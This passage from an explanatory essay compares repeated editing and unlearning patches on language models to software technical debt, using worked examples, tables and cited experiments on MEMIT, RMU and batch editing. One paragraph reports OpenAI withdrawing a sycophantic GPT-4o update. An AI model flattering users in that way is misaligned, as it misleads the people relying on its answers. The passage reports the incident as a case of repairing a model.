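The damage is additive if the loss from applying patches in sequence equals the sum of the losses from applying each one alone, and it compounds if the loss in sequence is larger. The loss in sequence can also be smaller than the sum.

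Suppose a model scores 60%, and patches A, B and C lower the score by 1, 2 and 3 points when each is applied alone. The separate losses add up to 6 points. The table shows a possible sequence for each outcome.

| Outcome | After A | After A and B | After all three | Loss in sequence | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 59 | 57 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
| Compounding | 59 | 55 | 48 | 12 | 6 |
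| Less than the sum | 59 | 58 | 57 | 3 | 6 |

In the additive case, patches A, B and C cause losses of 1, 2 and 3 points. Someone who saw only this sequence might conclude that patching was becoming more harmful, but C would have caused a 3-point loss even without the earlier patches. In the compounding case, B causes a loss of 4 points instead of 2, and C causes a loss of 7 instead of 3. If all three patches damage the same skill, the combined loss could instead be smaller than the sum of their separate losses, because a model can't lose the same skill twice.

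The comparison is fair only if each patch works as well in sequence as it does alone, since a patch that fails may do little damage. The developer should also try several orders and keep scores well above the level of guessing. Suppose 50 patches each lower the score by one point when applied alone. The separate losses add up to 50 points, but a model that starts at 60% on a four-option test can lose only about 35 before it is guessing, so compounding damage would look smaller than additive damage. Measurement errors add up too. If each separate loss has an independent standard error of one point, the sum of 50 losses has a standard error of about seven.

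### What existing experiments show about interest

Wuerkaixi and colleagues came closest to running this test. They compared unlearning in sequence with unlearning from fresh models and found that the damage compounded. Their result doesn't apply to every method, since editing methods that use lifelong normalization can work better after thousands of edits.

There is some evidence that MEMIT edits make later edits harder. *The Mirage of Model Editing* randomly divided 100 facts into five batches of 20 and inserted them into Llama 3 one batch at a time. Success on the first batch started high but dropped sharply as more batches followed, and new batches also became less successful. Because the division was random, the later facts should have been about as hard to insert as the earlier ones, though batches this small can differ by chance. The experiment did not measure how the edits affected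 general ability.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues measured order sensitivity, the difference in a score when the same two changes are applied in the opposite order. They combined 50 fact edits to Llama 3 with the removal of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. When they used fine-tuning for the edits and gradient ascent with a retain set for the removal, edit success was about 99% in the better order and 32% in the worse one. With RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal response to the unwanted material, the order changed edit success by no more than one percentage point for any of the three editing methods tested.

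Order sensitivity shows that two patches interfere with each other, but it can't replace comparing their combined loss with their separate losses. Two patches might each lower a model's score by one point alone and by ten points together, in either order. Order sensitivity would then be zero even though the damage compounds.

Later patches can also take more work even without extra damage to the weights. A new patch can undo an earlier safety fix, so a careful developer has to retest all the old fixes each time, which means nine sets of tests for the tenth patch and 99 for the hundredth. This resembles Cunningham's interest because the extra work falls on the people who make later changes. Automated testing makes the retesting manageable, as it does in software, but any fix that fails its old test still needs more work.

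So the third premise is true of some methods and false of others. This doesn't rule out the comparison, because not all quick code creates much debt either. But a developer can't assume that a model has become harder to patch just because it has had many patches.

### Three ways to repay

A developer can deal with accumulated damage by restoring saved weights, applying all the patches together to the original model, or retraining.

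| Method | What it removes | What remains or returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore saved weights | All changes since the copy was saved | Every fault that the patches had fixed | Storing a copy |
| Reapply all patches together | Damage that comes from applying them in turn | Damage from the combined patch | Keeping the data for every patch |
| Train again | Damage in the old weights | Faults that come from the data or training method | Computing power, data and new tests |

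Restoring an earlier version of the model is the fastest option. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, the full return to the previous version took about 24 hours. Before it began, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company also planned to refine its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Restoring is more like returning a purchase than repaying a loan, because it removes the debt but also gives up whatever the update improved.

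Retraining the model from scratch removes the most accumulated damage, but it also costs the most. It can lose old fixes if the developer has not kept the examples used to train them. A cheaper version, which OpenAI seems to use for its major updates, starts from the saved pre-trained model and repeats only the post-training.

### Reapplying the patches together

Reapplying all the patches is the closest equivalent to Cunningham's rewrite, because it keeps the corrections and removes some of the damage. In the earlier example with two edits, making the edits in turn sets the weights to (1.24, 0.32). The second key's output is then 1, as intended, but the first key's output has risen to 1.24. Solving for both facts together gives the weights (1, 0.5), which make both outputs exactly 1. The total change is also smaller, with a norm of about 1.12 instead of 1.28.

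The developer doesn't have to wait for all the facts to arrive. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* gives a formula for making edits one at a time that produces the same weights as a single batch. In a simplified form, it is

W_n = W_(n−1) + (v_n − W_(n−1)k_n) k_nᵀ A_n⁻¹

where A_n = A_(n−1) + k_n k_nᵀ

Here k_n is the key for the nth fact and v_n is its target value. The first bracket is the current weights' error on the new fact. The matrix A starts with the ordinary keys that the editor wants to protect and adds the key of each edited fact, so each new change disturbs earlier edits less. In the example, if the protection for ordinary keys is very weak, the second edit adds about (0, 0.5) instead of (0.24, 0.32), which leaves the first key's output almost unchanged.

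The potential gain from batching edits is large. In the paper's test on Llama 3, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence, with sharp drops in edit success and in the model's ability to judge a sentence's sentiment. In contrast, 10,000 edits applied in a single batch still worked.

The formula gives exactly the same result as a batch edit only if the keys and target values are the same in both cases. They usually differ if the editor finds each target on an already edited model. Rounding errors can also build up over many steps, as the paper acknowledges.

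*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same update in a method called RLSEdit, but adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the initial A, which penalizes moving away from the original weights. The time per edit doesn't grow with the number of earlier edits. The paper reports stable results over 10,000 edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with less drift from the original weights than MEMIT or AlphaEdit. Methods like these repay a little technical debt with every edit, so the developer never needs a separate rewrite.

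### When one large batch is worse

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, found that larger batches of edits do not always give better results. They made 4,096 CounterFact edits to one layer of Llama 3, in batches ranging from a single fact to all 4,096. With the editing method MEMIT, one batch of 4,096 gave the worst edit success, paraphrase score and combined score, while four batches of 1,024 gave the best overall result. Larger batches preserved neighbouring facts better, however. The pattern was similar for EMMET, another editing method.

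Yoon and colleagues found that batches of 1,024 were best, but they had tuned both editors at that size, which may have favoured it. MEMIT's λ sets the balance between new and old facts, and a larger batch shifts that balance because it contains more new facts. A fair comparison would tune λ separately for each batch size. They also didn't test general ability, where long sequences of edits often do the most harm.

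This result is consistent with the mathematics of batch editing. A single batch gives the best solution to the editor's own equation, but a model edited that way doesn't necessarily give the best answers.

The effect of batching also depends on the method. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that MEMIT worked best on Llama 3 when all the facts were in one batch and got sharply worse with smaller batches, while fine-tuning worked best with one fact at a time. The paper suggests that fine-tuning on a batch lowers the average error but can leave individual facts poorly learned, whereas MEMIT finds a target for each fact before combining them. Even with its best batch size, neither method reached 30% success with 1,000 edits in this stricter test.

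Reapplying old patches during fine-tuning can still help if the training makes several passes through them. The 100,000 edits by Yang and colleagues are the best evidence that a developer can keep up the maintenance that fact edits require over a long period, although the amount of retraining grows with the number of edits.

### Letting removal requests accumulate

The same choice arises in unlearning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that each removal in a sequence starts from a model that earlier removals have degraded. They ask whether developers should collect several requests and carry them out together. The experiments by Wuerkaixi and colleagues support combining them, since joint removal did much less harm than removing items one at a time.

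Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the opposite approach worked slightly better when they made an image classifier forget 5,000 images in five requests of 1,000. They compared recomputing the altered images on the updated model before each request with preparing them all in advance on the original model, and recomputing had the small advantage. They measured how thoroughly the classifier forgot, not how much damage the requests did, so the result is compatible with the finding for language models. But it suggests that a patch prepared for the original model may work less well on an updated one.

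Waiting also leaves known problems in the model for longer. If a developer processes requests once a month, someone's private data stays in the model for an average of two weeks after they ask for its removal. A dangerous behaviour may need fixing sooner. The developer can block it with a temporary filter or a change to the system prompt, as OpenAI did before restoring GPT-4o, and include the permanent fix in the next batch.

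### Where the comparison breaks down

Technical debt creates extra work only when someone changes the program, but a damaged model gives its users worse answers even if the developer never patches it again. Much of the harm from repeated edits is therefore closer to a defect than to interest on a debt. Only the part that makes later patches harder, more damaging or more expensive to test is technical debt in Cunningham's sense.

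Damage to a model is easier to measure than technical debt. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that technical debt provides no strict measure that a team can track over time, and warn that a team may still be working quickly while its debt grows. A developer with access to a model's weights can test each patch separately on a copy of the original model, whereas a software team can't easily repeat its history with each shortcut taken alone.

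Repeated patching differs most from technical debt in how the damage can be repaired. Programmers reduce technical debt by reading the code, working out what each part does, and reorganising it without changing what the program does. Nobody can yet do this with the weights of a large language model. Some methods tidy the weights without requiring that understanding. PRUNE, for example, shrinks the largest parts of the accumulated change, whether or not they are useful.

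Developers can restore an earlier version of either code or model weights exactly if someone has kept a copy. Programmers rarely do this to reduce technical debt, because they can usually improve the current version instead. Model developers have fewer alternatives to restoring an earlier copy. That copy has none of the damage from later patches, but it still has all the faults those patches corrected, so the developers have to find another way to fix them.
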